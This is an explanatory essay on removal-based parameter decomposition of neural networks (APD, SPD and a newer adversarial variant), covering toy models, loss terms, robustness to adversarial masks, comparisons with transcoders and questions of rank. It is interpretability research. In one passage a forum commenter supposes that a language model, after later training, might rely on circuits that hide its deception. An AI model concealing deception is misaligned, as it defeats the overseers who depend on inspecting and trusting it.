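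The two methods disagree on the down matrix of the one-layer network. APD split it into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, which amounts to one block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because k was badly chosen, and they say a single block better fits a then-unpublished mathematical theory of such networks. They also say they didn't know beforehand which answer was right. The tests therefore confirm a known answer only for the up matrices.

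The strength of the minimality loss affects the decomposition too. When Bushnaq and colleagues set it too low, several subcomponents in the up matrix responded to the same feature. When they set it too high, the down matrix split into roughly one part per feature, much as it had under APD. The second failure can be detected without knowing the correct decomposition, because importances that should be 1 fall well below 1 and the reconstruction error rises. For networks with unknown mechanisms, the researchers suggest inserting an identity matrix and adjusting the settings until SPD recovers it as a single block.

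The up matrices may also be an easier test than they seem. With 100 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, one can choose 100 read directions that each respond to one feature and give exactly zero on all the others. Splitting the up matrix along these directions makes every unused part removable, whatever the neurons do afterwards. SPD still found these directions without being told the features, while SVD could have returned at most 50 parts. But the result is weaker evidence that SPD can separate computations whose inputs already overlap. Bhagat and colleagues argued in 2025 that this network probably doesn't compute in superposition, which would make it a less useful model of larger networks.

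### Objections to the definition

Braun and colleagues assume that a network's mechanisms sum to its weights, which they call parameter linearity. If a network uses the same weights for several computations at once, it may seem that the mechanisms should sum to more than the weights. Braun and colleagues reply that existing theories of computation in superposition build networks by adding the weights of separate circuits. The circuits interfere with one another slightly, but their sum is still the whole network, and there can't be more circuits than weights. They accept that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds for real networks.

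In the forum discussion of *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), a reader pointed out a connection with task arithmetic, in which researchers fine-tune a model on a task, take the difference between the new and old weights, and add it to or subtract it from other models. The reply was that observations from several fields that suggest linearity in the weights had informed APD, but that task arithmetic seemed to be more about editing models and comparing similar ones. Task arithmetic shows that changes to the weights can add up, which makes APD's assumption more believable, but the weights of a single trained network might still not divide into separate mechanisms.

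Another objection is that removal can't separate two circuits that the network needs on every input, because any way of dividing them leaves two necessary parts. The same is true of circuits that the network always uses together. In the forum discussion of the 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, one participant accepted that such cases are difficult but said that the problem becomes much more manageable once the circuits aren't in use nearly all the time. One could also argue that two circuits the network always uses together are a single mechanism for most purposes. SVD would still list separate directions in such a matrix, but not because the network uses them separately.

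One block may be the right answer for the toy network's down matrix, but a researcher learns little about what the layer writes from a single part of rank 50. If the down matrices of language models also came out as single blocks, the definition could be sound and still not help much.

A more basic doubt is whether large networks are sparse enough. Another commenter on the work of Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that things "don't seem very sparse in Transformers", but wouldn't be surprised if small transformers had complete sparse explanations that people could understand, because the world they model can probably be explained sparsely. The toy networks can't settle this because their designers made each feature active on only 1% of inputs. Testing it in a language model would require counting the subcomponents necessary for each token and checking that removing the others preserves the output.

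## Removal-based decomposition of a whole language model

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published a removal-based decomposition of a complete language model with about 67 million parameters. They had trained the model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices in the model's four layers, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the vocabulary matrix.

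SPD had worked on toy networks, and Christensen and Smith had applied it to parts of GPT-2 small. But in language models it gave low importances to subcomponents that couldn't safely be removed in every combination, and removing some combinations made the reconstruction worse than random. The new method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), searches for these combinations during training.

### Finding the worst masks

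SPD's masks have the form m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn at random. If thousands of subcomponents have a causal importance g of 0, nearly every draw leaves about half of their combined weight in place. Random masks therefore almost never remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once, but an explanation based only on the important ones depends on that removal being harmless.

VPD keeps the random masks and adds a second set, for which it chooses the numbers r by gradient ascent. It runs the masked network, measures the distance D between its output and the original's, and calculates how D changes with each r. It then moves every r in the direction that increases D:

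r ← r + η ∂D/∂r, clipped to the range from 0 to 1

Here η is the step size. The search can't change subcomponents with an importance of 1.

For the two unimportant parts that add 3 and −3 to an output, random masks give an average squared error of 1.5. If the masks start at 0.6 and 0.5, gradient ascent pushes m₁ up to 1 and m₂ down to 0, which raises the squared error to 9. Training might keep the importances low despite an average error of 1.5, but it is less likely to do so when the error is 9.

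An unrestricted search would be too strict. In a network that uses superposition, idle circuits interfere slightly with the ones in use. Suppose 10,000 idle parts each change an output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards, so that they cancel. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3, but removing only the 5,000 parts that push it down shifts it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues wouldn't want to call these parts important, because the network isn't really using them.

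They solve this by using the same masks for many inputs. Interference varies from one input to the next, so masks tuned to the interference on one text have little effect on another. If one set of masks is used for 100 inputs with unrelated interference, it can shift the outputs in this example by only 4 or 5 on average. A systematic flaw, such as two parts that cancel on every input, is still just as easy to exploit.

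Sharing masks also fits how people would use a decomposition. For example, someone might try to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the parts that are important only in texts about biology. They would apply the same removal to every text, and that removal is very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated text by chance. However, if the decomposition had a systematic flaw, the removal could change the model's behaviour on many unrelated texts.

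A full search on every training batch would take too long, so VPD carries the values of r over from one batch to the next. A batch has 64 texts of 512 tokens, and each of these 32,768 token positions has its own values. VPD updates them three times per batch, typically by about 0.01, so they can't adapt much to any one text. The subcomponents may also change in a way that traps the search at harmless masks. To evaluate a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a new search on each batch, take more steps, and share one set of values across all texts in the batch.

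### The remainder and the other penalties

The subcomponents rarely add up exactly to the original matrix, so VPD defines a remainder for each matrix:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ)

The remainder can have any rank, so it could contain a complicated computation. To prevent this, VPD fixes its importance at 0. The network then has to work with any fraction of the remainder removed, including fractions chosen by the adversarial search, as with any other unimportant part. Training also penalises the mean of the remainder's squared entries.

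Another penalty deals with subcomponents that do unrelated jobs. If two circuits write in the same direction u but read different directions v₁ and v₂, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ also has rank one. The merged subcomponent is important whenever either circuit is. If the two are never important at once, merging them leaves the total importance unchanged, so SPD's minimality loss doesn't favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when the input matched its read direction and something unrelated when the input pointed the opposite way.

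VPD therefore charges more per use for parts that the network uses often. Let s be the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over all the tokens in a batch. The frequency penalty is proportional to

Σ s log₂(1 + s)

summed over all subcomponents. A part with an importance of 1 on 1,000 tokens adds about 10,000 to this sum, while two parts that are each important on 500 tokens add about 9,000 together. Splitting therefore pays if each half is important on only half of the tokens.

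The theoretical motivation for the formula is that keeping the total error low requires storing frequently used parts more precisely. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose it largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best. The formula could also split up a general mechanism. If a network used one rank-one part to detect all opening brackets, but round and square brackets reached it along different directions, replacing it with two narrower parts would lower the penalty.

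The complete loss has five terms:

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_random + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_remainder

L_adversarial and L_random are Kullback–Leibler divergences between the original output and the output under each kind of mask. L_importance is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum when p is 2 but about 0.4 when p is 0.4, so reducing small importances to 0 lowers the loss much more late in training. If two parts are redundant, the final exponent also makes the sum smaller when one of them has an importance of 1 than when they share the importance.

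VPD predicts the importances with a single transformer instead of SPD's many small networks. It receives the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position in the text, so it can use information from later layers, which SPD's predictors couldn't. It can also use later tokens, which can be useful when a part matters at one token only because a later token attends to it. The transformer's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model has.

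SPD mistakenly allowed slightly negative masks, which the new method fixes. In the toy networks, a down matrix had split into about one part per feature when the minimality loss was too strong. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this splitting largely disappears once masks can't go below zero.

### How much of the model the parts reproduce

Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, 9,972 ended up alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On an average token, 205 subcomponents had an importance above 0, about 2% of those alive and eight or nine per matrix. The last layer had the most, with 92 per token, and the second layer had the fewest, with 19.

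So this model is sparse as the definition requires, as long as those 205 subcomponents are enough to reproduce its output. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this using cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, where lower values are better. They also found the point in training at which the original model had the same cross-entropy, and expressed it as a share of that model's total training compute. All the rows below except the first leave out the remainder.

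| Parts kept | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The result for random masks looks good partly because they leave in about half of the unimportant weight. The count of 205 belongs to the row for importance above 0, where the cross-entropy is 2.94. Keeping only those subcomponents lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The generated text still resembles the original model's in most cases, but the reduced model predicts no better than the original did after about 12% of its training.

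A small rise in cross-entropy means a large drop in the percentage of compute recovered, because cross-entropy falls slowly late in training. Dropping the remainder raises cross-entropy by only 0.01 but reduces the compute recovered by almost 18 percentage points. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's 8 to 27% covers every layer, but of a far smaller model, so I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

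VPD never trains on the last four rows of the table. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training on them makes near-perfect reconstruction trivial, but they don't regard this as evidence of a better decomposition. The importance predictor has access to the whole text, so it could select parts that together give the right output by a route the original network doesn't use. The cross-entropy of 2.94, reached without this training, is probably better evidence of a good decomposition than a perfect score reached with it would be.

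In the forum thread where Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD, a commenter worried that the method depends on parts that affect few tokens. The commenter argued that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind a model's attempts to hide deception, might be active on many tokens if later training had made the model rely on them. A team member replied that VPD can find parts that are used on nearly every token. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which together direct attention to recent tokens, are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The team member added that separating several frequently used circuits in one layer should also lower the training loss in theory, but didn't know whether this would work in practice.

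### Sparsity compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders, each of which replaces one MLP layer, and with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to later layers. They replaced all four MLP layers with each method's sparse description and measured how much the cross-entropy rose.

Active parts are hard to count fairly because they differ in size. A feature in a per-layer transcoder has a read vector and a write vector of 768 numbers each, for a total of 1,536. A subcomponent of an up or down matrix has 3,840, and VPD needs subcomponents from both matrices to describe one MLP layer. The researchers therefore counted active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer, and total parameters in the active parts. By all three measures, VPD raised cross-entropy less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity.

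This comparison favours VPD, because the researchers trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations but trained VPD on the model's final output. When they trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD no longer outperformed them. They used three versions of the test. In the clean-input version, each transcoder receives the original model's activations. In the error-propagating version, it receives activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The single-layer version replaces one MLP layer at a time.

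| Method | Rise in cross-entropy on its own version | Rise on another version |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean-input training | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Per-layer transcoders, error-propagating training | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean-input) |
| Per-layer transcoders, single-layer training | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four layers replaced) |
| VPD, importance above 0 | 0.32–0.42 on all three versions | |

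For the lowest loss with a given number of active parts, a transcoder trained for that purpose is better than VPD. With 16 active features per layer, clean-input transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. But their accuracy collapses when the inputs change, which suggests that they learn to compensate for one another's errors as well as to reproduce the MLP layers. Cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern.

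VPD's stability supports the claim that its parts belong to the original network, since a masked matrix still uses the network's own weights and nonlinear functions. Training also contributes to this stability, because the masks expose VPD to many patterns of ablation. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the three versions might also be more stable, but the comparison doesn't include one. It is unclear why VPD's rise here is larger than the 0.23 rise from masking all 24 matrices.

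### How readable the subcomponents are

Many subcomponents respond to a recognisable kind of token. In the second attention layer, one key subcomponent responds to "it", and one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. One value subcomponent responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&". Another responds to words for times and places, such as "December" and "South". Bushnaq and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they also ran an automated comparison with transcoders.

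The comparison uses intruder detection, in which a language model sees several texts on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For VPD, a subcomponent counted as active when its importance exceeded a threshold, and raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 greatly improved the scores. With the higher threshold, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained to reproduce activations and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

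The threshold seems reasonable, since ignoring importances below 0.1 raises the cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95. However, it means the weakest activations are much harder to interpret. The test also measures only whether the texts have something in common, and an automated label can still misidentify what that is. For example, two query subcomponents tend to respond just after the first token of a text, but the language model that wrote the labels missed this.

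In the test, VPD's parts were about as readable as the features of ordinary transcoders. The test didn't include singular directions, so it doesn't show whether VPD's parts are more readable than the parts SVD would give for the same matrices.

### How strict the removal test should be

Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme version of the trick with specialist networks to explain why unimportant parts must be removable in any combination. In this version, each text in the training data has its own low-rank part, which reproduces the original model's output on that text, and a filler part makes all the parts sum to the original weights.

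Each text needs only one of these parts, but together they amount to a lookup table. One can build them without examining the network's internal workings, and they are useless on new texts.

Random masks are enough to expose the lookup table, as they were with the specialists. The example is therefore a good argument against checking the output only when all the unimportant parts are removed at once, but it doesn't show how thorough an adversarial search needs to be.

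A better argument for a thorough search is that researchers want to combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts explains the output on one text and a second set explains the output on another. Any part that appears only in the second set is unimportant on the first text, so adding it shouldn't change the output there. The two sets together should then explain both texts, and adding more sets in this way could eventually explain everything the model does. This requires the output to stay the same when some unimportant parts are fully present and the rest are absent, a combination that random masks almost never produce.

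A control run supports adversarial training. Bushnaq and colleagues trained an otherwise identical decomposition without the adversarial loss. The decomposition trained with the loss had much better cross-entropy, especially when the values of r were small, so that the masks removed nearly all of each unimportant subcomponent. This is close to what a sparse explanation assumes. A simpler change, such as drawing more of the random masks near 0, might bring some of the same benefit, but the control run doesn't test that.

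In the forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the importance of adversarial ablation casts doubt on most other methods for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task. The same doubt applies to Ahmad and colleagues' masks over singular directions, which reproduced the output under only one ablation. Other combinations of the discarded directions might have changed it.

VPD itself is robust only to a limited search for damaging masks. With masks shared across 128 texts, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8, so the longer searches make the model confidently wrong. They change only parts that VPD classifies as partly or wholly removable.

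Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account for general readers, says that the search helps to ensure that the parts labelled unimportant are "truly irrelevant". The results of the longer searches don't support a claim that strong. Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious in the full paper, writing that the decomposition is less robust than they would like but could probably be made substantially more robust. They don't expect or want complete robustness, because some interference is harmless.

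Some of the failures are probably due to systematic flaws rather than harmless interference. The search had to use the same masks on 128 texts, which makes it hard to exploit interference that differs between texts. Some failures may also come from testing subcomponents separately. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, removing the whole mechanism may be harmless even when removing just one of them isn't. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so its test is stricter than one that removes whole mechanisms.

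Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a practical standard: a decomposition is robust enough if it survives the ablations people are likely to perform when they study or edit the model. They accept that idle circuits slightly affect the output, so an explanation that omits them is mostly, but not completely, faithful. The standard seems sensible for a single edit, where one can check the result. It is harder to apply to combined explanations, which involve a very large number of ablations, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for these.

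One could test this directly by keeping the parts that are important on one text, adding parts important on more and more other texts, and checking whether the output on the first text stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly propose improving the adversarial search by concentrating on masks built from the parts that are important on other texts in the batch.

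## Does a matrix have more parts than its rank?

A matrix of rank r has only r nonzero singular values, so singular value decomposition splits it into at most r parts. Advocates of removal-based decomposition think this limit is too low, because a network that uses superposition can pass more features through a matrix than the matrix has dimensions.

### Three inputs in two dimensions

Let W have the rows (1, −½, −½) and (0, √3/2, −√3/2). Its three columns are unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose only one of the three inputs is active at a time, so the output always lies along one column.

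W has rank two, so SVD gives two parts. Both singular values are √1.5 (about 1.22), so any two perpendicular write directions are equally valid. An input doesn't use a part whose write direction is perpendicular to that input's column. We can point one write direction along the first column, which makes the other perpendicular to it, so the first input uses only one part. The other two columns aren't perpendicular to either write direction, so the second and third inputs use both parts, for an average of 5/3 parts per input. No other choice of write directions gives a lower average, because no two columns are perpendicular.

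Splitting W by columns gives three parts, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, and each input uses exactly one of them.

Two parts are enough for half of this improvement. W is also the sum of two skewed parts. One writes the first column and reads (1, −1, 0), and the other writes the third column and reads (0, −1, 1). The first and third inputs use one part each and the second uses both, for an average of 4/3. Two parts can't bring the average down to 1, because two of the inputs would have to share a part. A rank-one part writes in only one direction, and the three columns of W point in different directions.

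The third part is worth having only if the inputs are sparse. The last three columns of the table assume that each input is active independently for the stated share of the time, at varying strength.

| Split of W | Parts | Average in use, one input at a time | Each input active 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, best orientation | 2 | 1.67 | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.99 |
| Skewed pair | 2 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 1.50 | 1.98 |
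| Columns | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 2.70 |

When each input is active 50% of the time, the columns and the skewed pair need the same number of parts on average. Above 50%, the skewed pair needs fewer. SVD needs fewer than the columns only above about 59%. The case for more parts than the rank therefore depends partly on the data, because it assumes that each feature is absent most of the time. In this example it doesn't depend on later layers, since a column has no effect when its input is inactive, whatever those layers do.

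A matrix of rank two can be split into three parts without redundancy. The three columns of W add up to zero, so they are redundant as directions in the plane, but the three parts have their nonzero entries in different places, so none of them is a combination of the other two. Braun and colleagues make the same point about their toy network, whose parts imply an overcomplete set of directions for the activations but not for the weights. The number of independent parts can't exceed the number of weights, which is six for W and 589,824 for a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns.

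### Recovering the columns of a toy network

The five-feature toy network has the same structure. It is the smaller of two versions of the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

and training pushes the output x̂ to match the input x. Most entries of x are zero, and the active ones lie between 0 and 1. W squeezes the features into fewer dimensions, and its transpose expands them again. In the smaller version, the columns of W form a regular pentagon. In the larger version, 40 features share ten dimensions.

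Braun and colleagues also take the columns of W to be the correct parts. An active feature needs little more than its own column, because its interference with other features is small enough for the ReLU to remove. SVD returns at most two parts in the smaller version and ten in the larger, so it can't find all the columns in either.

Two measures were used to assess how well APD recovered the columns of W. Each column is matched with the component whose version of that column points in the most similar direction. The direction score is the average cosine similarity of these matches, and the length ratio compares the lengths of the matched columns. Both equal 1 for a perfect match. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same measures for SPD and also tested versions of the network with an identity matrix between W and its transpose.

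| Method | Features and dimensions | Identity matrix added | Direction score for W | Length ratio for W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD | 5 in 2 | No | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| APD | 40 in 10 | No | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| SPD | 5 in 2 | No | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| SPD | 40 in 10 | No | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| SPD | 5 in 2 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| SPD | 40 in 10 | Yes | 1.000 | 1.031 |

These scores can't show that APD separated the columns, because a single component equal to the whole of W would match every column perfectly and score 1 on both measures. The plots of the individual components do show this separation, at least for the five-feature network. The direction score is stronger evidence for SPD. All the columns of a rank-one subcomponent lie along the same line, so one subcomponent can't match two columns of a pentagon, and a perfect score requires at least five subcomponents.

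SPD could also have used more than five subcomponents in the five-feature network, since 20 were available. Five of them each learned one column, and the other 15 shrank to a negligible size. The result held for different random starting points.

APD was much less reliable in two dimensions. To make it work, Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that didn't help in other settings. They attribute the unreliability to the strong interference between five features in a plane. They suspect that interference also contributed to the short lengths, because a component can reproduce some of the noise in the output by including small amounts of the other features' columns.

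### Why the identity matrix has only two parts

All five features also pass through the added identity matrix, but SPD split it into only two parts, and into only ten in the 40-feature network. The smaller network therefore has seven parts in total and the larger has 50, as Bushnaq and colleagues had predicted. APD failed to find the right parts in these networks.

W and the identity matrix receive different inputs. In W's input, each feature has its own coordinate, so a part of W can respond to one feature and not to the other four. The identity matrix receives W's output, where the features are five directions in a plane. A read direction in that plane can be perpendicular to at most one of them, so every part of the identity matrix responds to at least four of the five features.

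One could still write the identity as a sum of five parts, each of which reads and writes one feature's direction. If the directions have length one, each part must have a strength of 2/5 for the sum to equal the identity. When one feature is active, its own part passes on only 40% of the signal, and the other parts supply the remaining 60%. Removing those other parts would change the output, so the network depends on them too, and five parts are a longer description than two.

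This matrix does the same thing to all five features, so a separate part for each would repeat one fact five times. Someone who cares about the features themselves might still want five parts. SPD's answer seems right here, so the number of features passing through a matrix doesn't by itself determine the number of parts.

It also reveals a gap in the toy evidence, none of which shows that a matrix can have more parts than input dimensions. In every toy network, SPD found at most as many parts in a matrix as the larger of its two dimensions: five for a 2 by 5 matrix, 40 for 10 by 40, and 100 for 50 by 1,000. In a language model, the query, key, value and up matrices all read from the residual stream, and their rank can be as high as the number of dimensions in the stream. If a matrix with that rank had more parts than its rank, it would also have more parts than input dimensions. The features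 in the stream are probably already in superposition, which makes this case more like the identity matrix than like W.

Training may also arrange a network's features so that the question seldom arises. When Franco and colleagues trained toy attention heads, the features each head needed became nearly perpendicular, and singular vectors then matched them well.

### Counting the parts of a language model

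In the language model that VPD decomposed, the smaller dimension of each of the 24 matrices is 768, so their combined rank is at most 18,432. That is nearly twice the 9,972 subcomponents that ended up alive. VPD therefore didn't need more parts than the rank for the whole model, and it didn't for any single layer either.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Highest possible combined rank | Alive as a share of that rank (%) |
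|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 4,608 | 80 |
| Second | 848 | 4,608 | 18 |
| Third | 1,943 | 4,608 | 42 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 4,608 | 75 |

These totals don't show whether any individual matrix has more parts than its rank. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each query and key matrix only 512 subcomponents, so those matrices could not have more parts than their rank of 768. The value and attention-output matrices could have up to 1,024 each, the up matrices 3,072 and the down matrices 3,584.

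In the second layer, 15 subcomponents were alive in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. The remaining 462 were in the two MLP matrices, so every matrix in this layer had well under 768.

At least one matrix in each of the first and fourth layers may well have more alive subcomponents than its rank, though the layer totals don't settle this. If the value, output, up and down matrices of the first layer each had no more than 768 alive subcomponents, they would account for at most 3,072 of the layer's 3,709. The query and key matrices would need to have the other 637, out of a possible 1,024. In the fourth layer they would need to have 400. In the second layer they have only 63 of the 848, or about 7%. The same share would be roughly 280 in the first layer and 260 in the fourth, short of the 637 and 400 needed.

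The second layer is a poor guide to the others, though, because its low counts may reflect a failure of the method instead of a simpler layer. Its up-matrix subcomponents share neurons on the same tokens unusually often, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign that the layer's decomposition is "somewhat pathological".

The result also depends on which subcomponents count as alive. The figure of 9,972 includes every subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million. Counting only subcomponents that are active at least once per million tokens gives between 6,500 and 7,000 for the same decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the average because some subcomponents have very weak, meaningless activations, which make it hard to choose a cutoff for counting activations. The argument that some matrices have more parts than their rank is much weaker with the lower total.

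The limits on the number of subcomponents probably didn't lower the total. When the researchers trained decompositions with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, the number alive by the second definition stayed in the same range.

### How 15 parts can describe a matrix of rank 768

A trained matrix almost always has full rank. The 15 alive parts of the second layer's query matrix can't rebuild it, because 15 rank-one parts add up to a matrix of rank 15 at most. The other 497 subcomponents and the remainder make up the difference. Since there are only 512 subcomponents, the remainder must have a rank of at least 256.

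The dead subcomponents in this model differ from the surplus ones in the toy networks. In the five-feature network, five parts rebuilt W completely, so there were no weights left for the others to contain. In the language model, training also penalises the remainder, which favours putting weights that aren't needed for any input into the dead subcomponents. These subcomponents therefore probably contain weights, even though the network can do without them.

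A matrix can have fewer alive parts than its rank. Suppose the inputs to a two-by-two identity matrix always lie on the horizontal axis. The matrix has rank two, but the part that reads the vertical axis always receives zero, so only one part is alive. A part is also dead if nothing later in the network uses its output. Braun and colleagues expected removal-based methods to ignore both kinds of direction.

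Plain SVD includes such directions, but a factorisation weighted by the data and by later layers would also give them little or no strength, so they don't justify having more parts than the rank. If most matrices in language models resemble the second layer's query matrix, limiting the number of parts to the rank does no harm, and the choice between the methods depends on whether SVD finds the right directions.

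It may also be better to compare the number of alive parts with the rank of the portion of the matrix that the network uses, rather than the rank of the full matrix. If the network uses only a rank-100 portion of a value matrix, 226 alive parts would be overcomplete for that portion, even though 226 is far below 768. To test for this, one could add up only the alive parts of a matrix and take the SVD of the sum. If the sum of 226 parts has only about 100 non-negligible singular values, the portion in use has more parts than its rank.

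For explaining a single output, the number of parts in use at once matters more than the total. Bushnaq and colleagues advise checking that this number is well below the rank of the matrices. In their own model it is, with eight or nine parts in use per matrix on an average token. The fourth layer uses the most, but still too few for its down matrix to behave like the one in the toy network, where every part was active at once.

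### When one part contains several circuits

A rank-one part can also be too large a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network, which they credit to Alex Gibson, that runs 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share exactly the same source or target neurons. Since the circuits in a group share a read or write direction, they add up to a single rank-one matrix, and the 64 circuits can merge into eight parts. The number of parts would then be below the rank limit of 21, even though the number of circuits is about three times that limit.

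The minimality loss does not favor separating the eight circuits in a group, because the network needs one part per input either way. This problem does not arise for the three columns at 120 degrees, but only because they point in different directions. If all three pointed the same way, the matrix would have rank one, and each input would use one part whether we kept the columns separate or merged them.

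Bushnaq and colleagues regard the merged parts as a failure, because on any input seven eighths of the circuits in the active part are irrelevant. Merged parts would also be hard to interpret, since each would respond in eight unrelated situations. VPD's frequency penalty favours the 64 separate parts, but the researcher has to choose its strength. If the penalty is too weak, VPD tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles.

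The count of 9,972 therefore depends partly on that choice, and a stronger penalty might give more matrices more subcomponents than their rank. A high count also wouldn't prove that the network has that many mechanisms, since the 50 subcomponents in the down matrix of the one-layer toy network amounted to only one mechanism.

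## Do later nonlinearities change which parts there are?

Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD differs from SVD partly because it takes later nonlinearities into account. The example of three columns at 120 degrees doesn't support this, because the case for separating the columns doesn't depend on later layers. To show that later nonlinearities matter, we need a matrix whose best split depends on the layers after it.

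### Thresholds

Suppose a unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 0.2, and 0 otherwise. On some network input, one part of a matrix adds 0.1 to the unit and nothing else reaches it. The unit outputs 0 with or without the part, so one can remove the part on that input without loss.

If another part adds 0.15 to the same unit, the total is 0.25 and the output is 0.05. Removing either part now brings the output to 0, so the network needs both.

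In this example, the threshold only changes which parts are in use, but a threshold can also change which split is best. Suppose a matrix has three rows and two columns, its rows are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and each input points along one of the rows. A unit input along the first row gives (1, −½, −½), which a ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0).

We can split this matrix into its three rows, one part per output. On that input, the second and third parts only make their outputs negative, and the ReLU would set those outputs to zero. We can therefore remove either part or both, wholly or partly, without changing the ReLU's output. If there is no ReLU and later layers use the whole output, removing either part changes its output from −½ to 0, so all three parts are necessary for every input.

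| Split | Parts | Average needed, no ReLU | Average needed, ReLU next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, best orientation | 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Skewed pair | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Rows | 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The split into rows is the worst of these without the ReLU and the best with it. With the ReLU, the matrix has three useful parts but only two input dimensions. An SVD weighted by the data and by later layers wouldn't find these three parts, because it still returns at most two.

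So later nonlinearities can change the parts in principle, but the toy networks provide little evidence that SPD relies on this. The second half of the five-feature network has the same form as this example, since its ReLU removes interference between features. But it shares its weights with the first half, where the columns can be separated without a ReLU.

### Gradients and removal

Now suppose a unit passes on its input up to a maximum of 1, and one part adds 3 to an input that is otherwise 0. Small changes to the part have no effect, so the gradient is zero, yet removing the part takes the output from 1 to 0. In the threshold example, the gradient was also zero when the part adding 0.1 acted alone, but removing that part didn't change the output. We therefore can't tell from a zero gradient whether the network needs a part.

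Gradients can also overestimate the effect of removing a part. If a ReLU receives +3 from one part and −2.5 from another, it outputs 0.5. The gradient predicts that removing the first part will lower the output by 3, but the output falls by only 0.5, to zero.

For reasons like this, SPD replaced APD's gradient attributions with removal. To support the change, Bushnaq and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that some attribution methods failed basic sanity checks. They also cite Syed and colleagues as evidence that gradients are often poor approximations of causal importance. However, the paper by Syed and colleagues is titled *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and attribution patching uses gradients. Inaccurate estimates can still rank parts well, and APD mainly needed a ranking.

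More recent work gives stronger evidence. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change from a gradient, which is much cheaper. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error of the estimate in five model families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. If δ is the change in the activation, the error is

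½δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where H describes how the output score curves as the activation changes.

Most of the error came from nonlinearities in later layers rather than the component itself. The curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature was worse than not correcting it, and produced errors above 750%. This supports testing the whole network rather than only the next nonlinear step, although Zhang and Wang patched activations and didn't remove parts of weight matrices.

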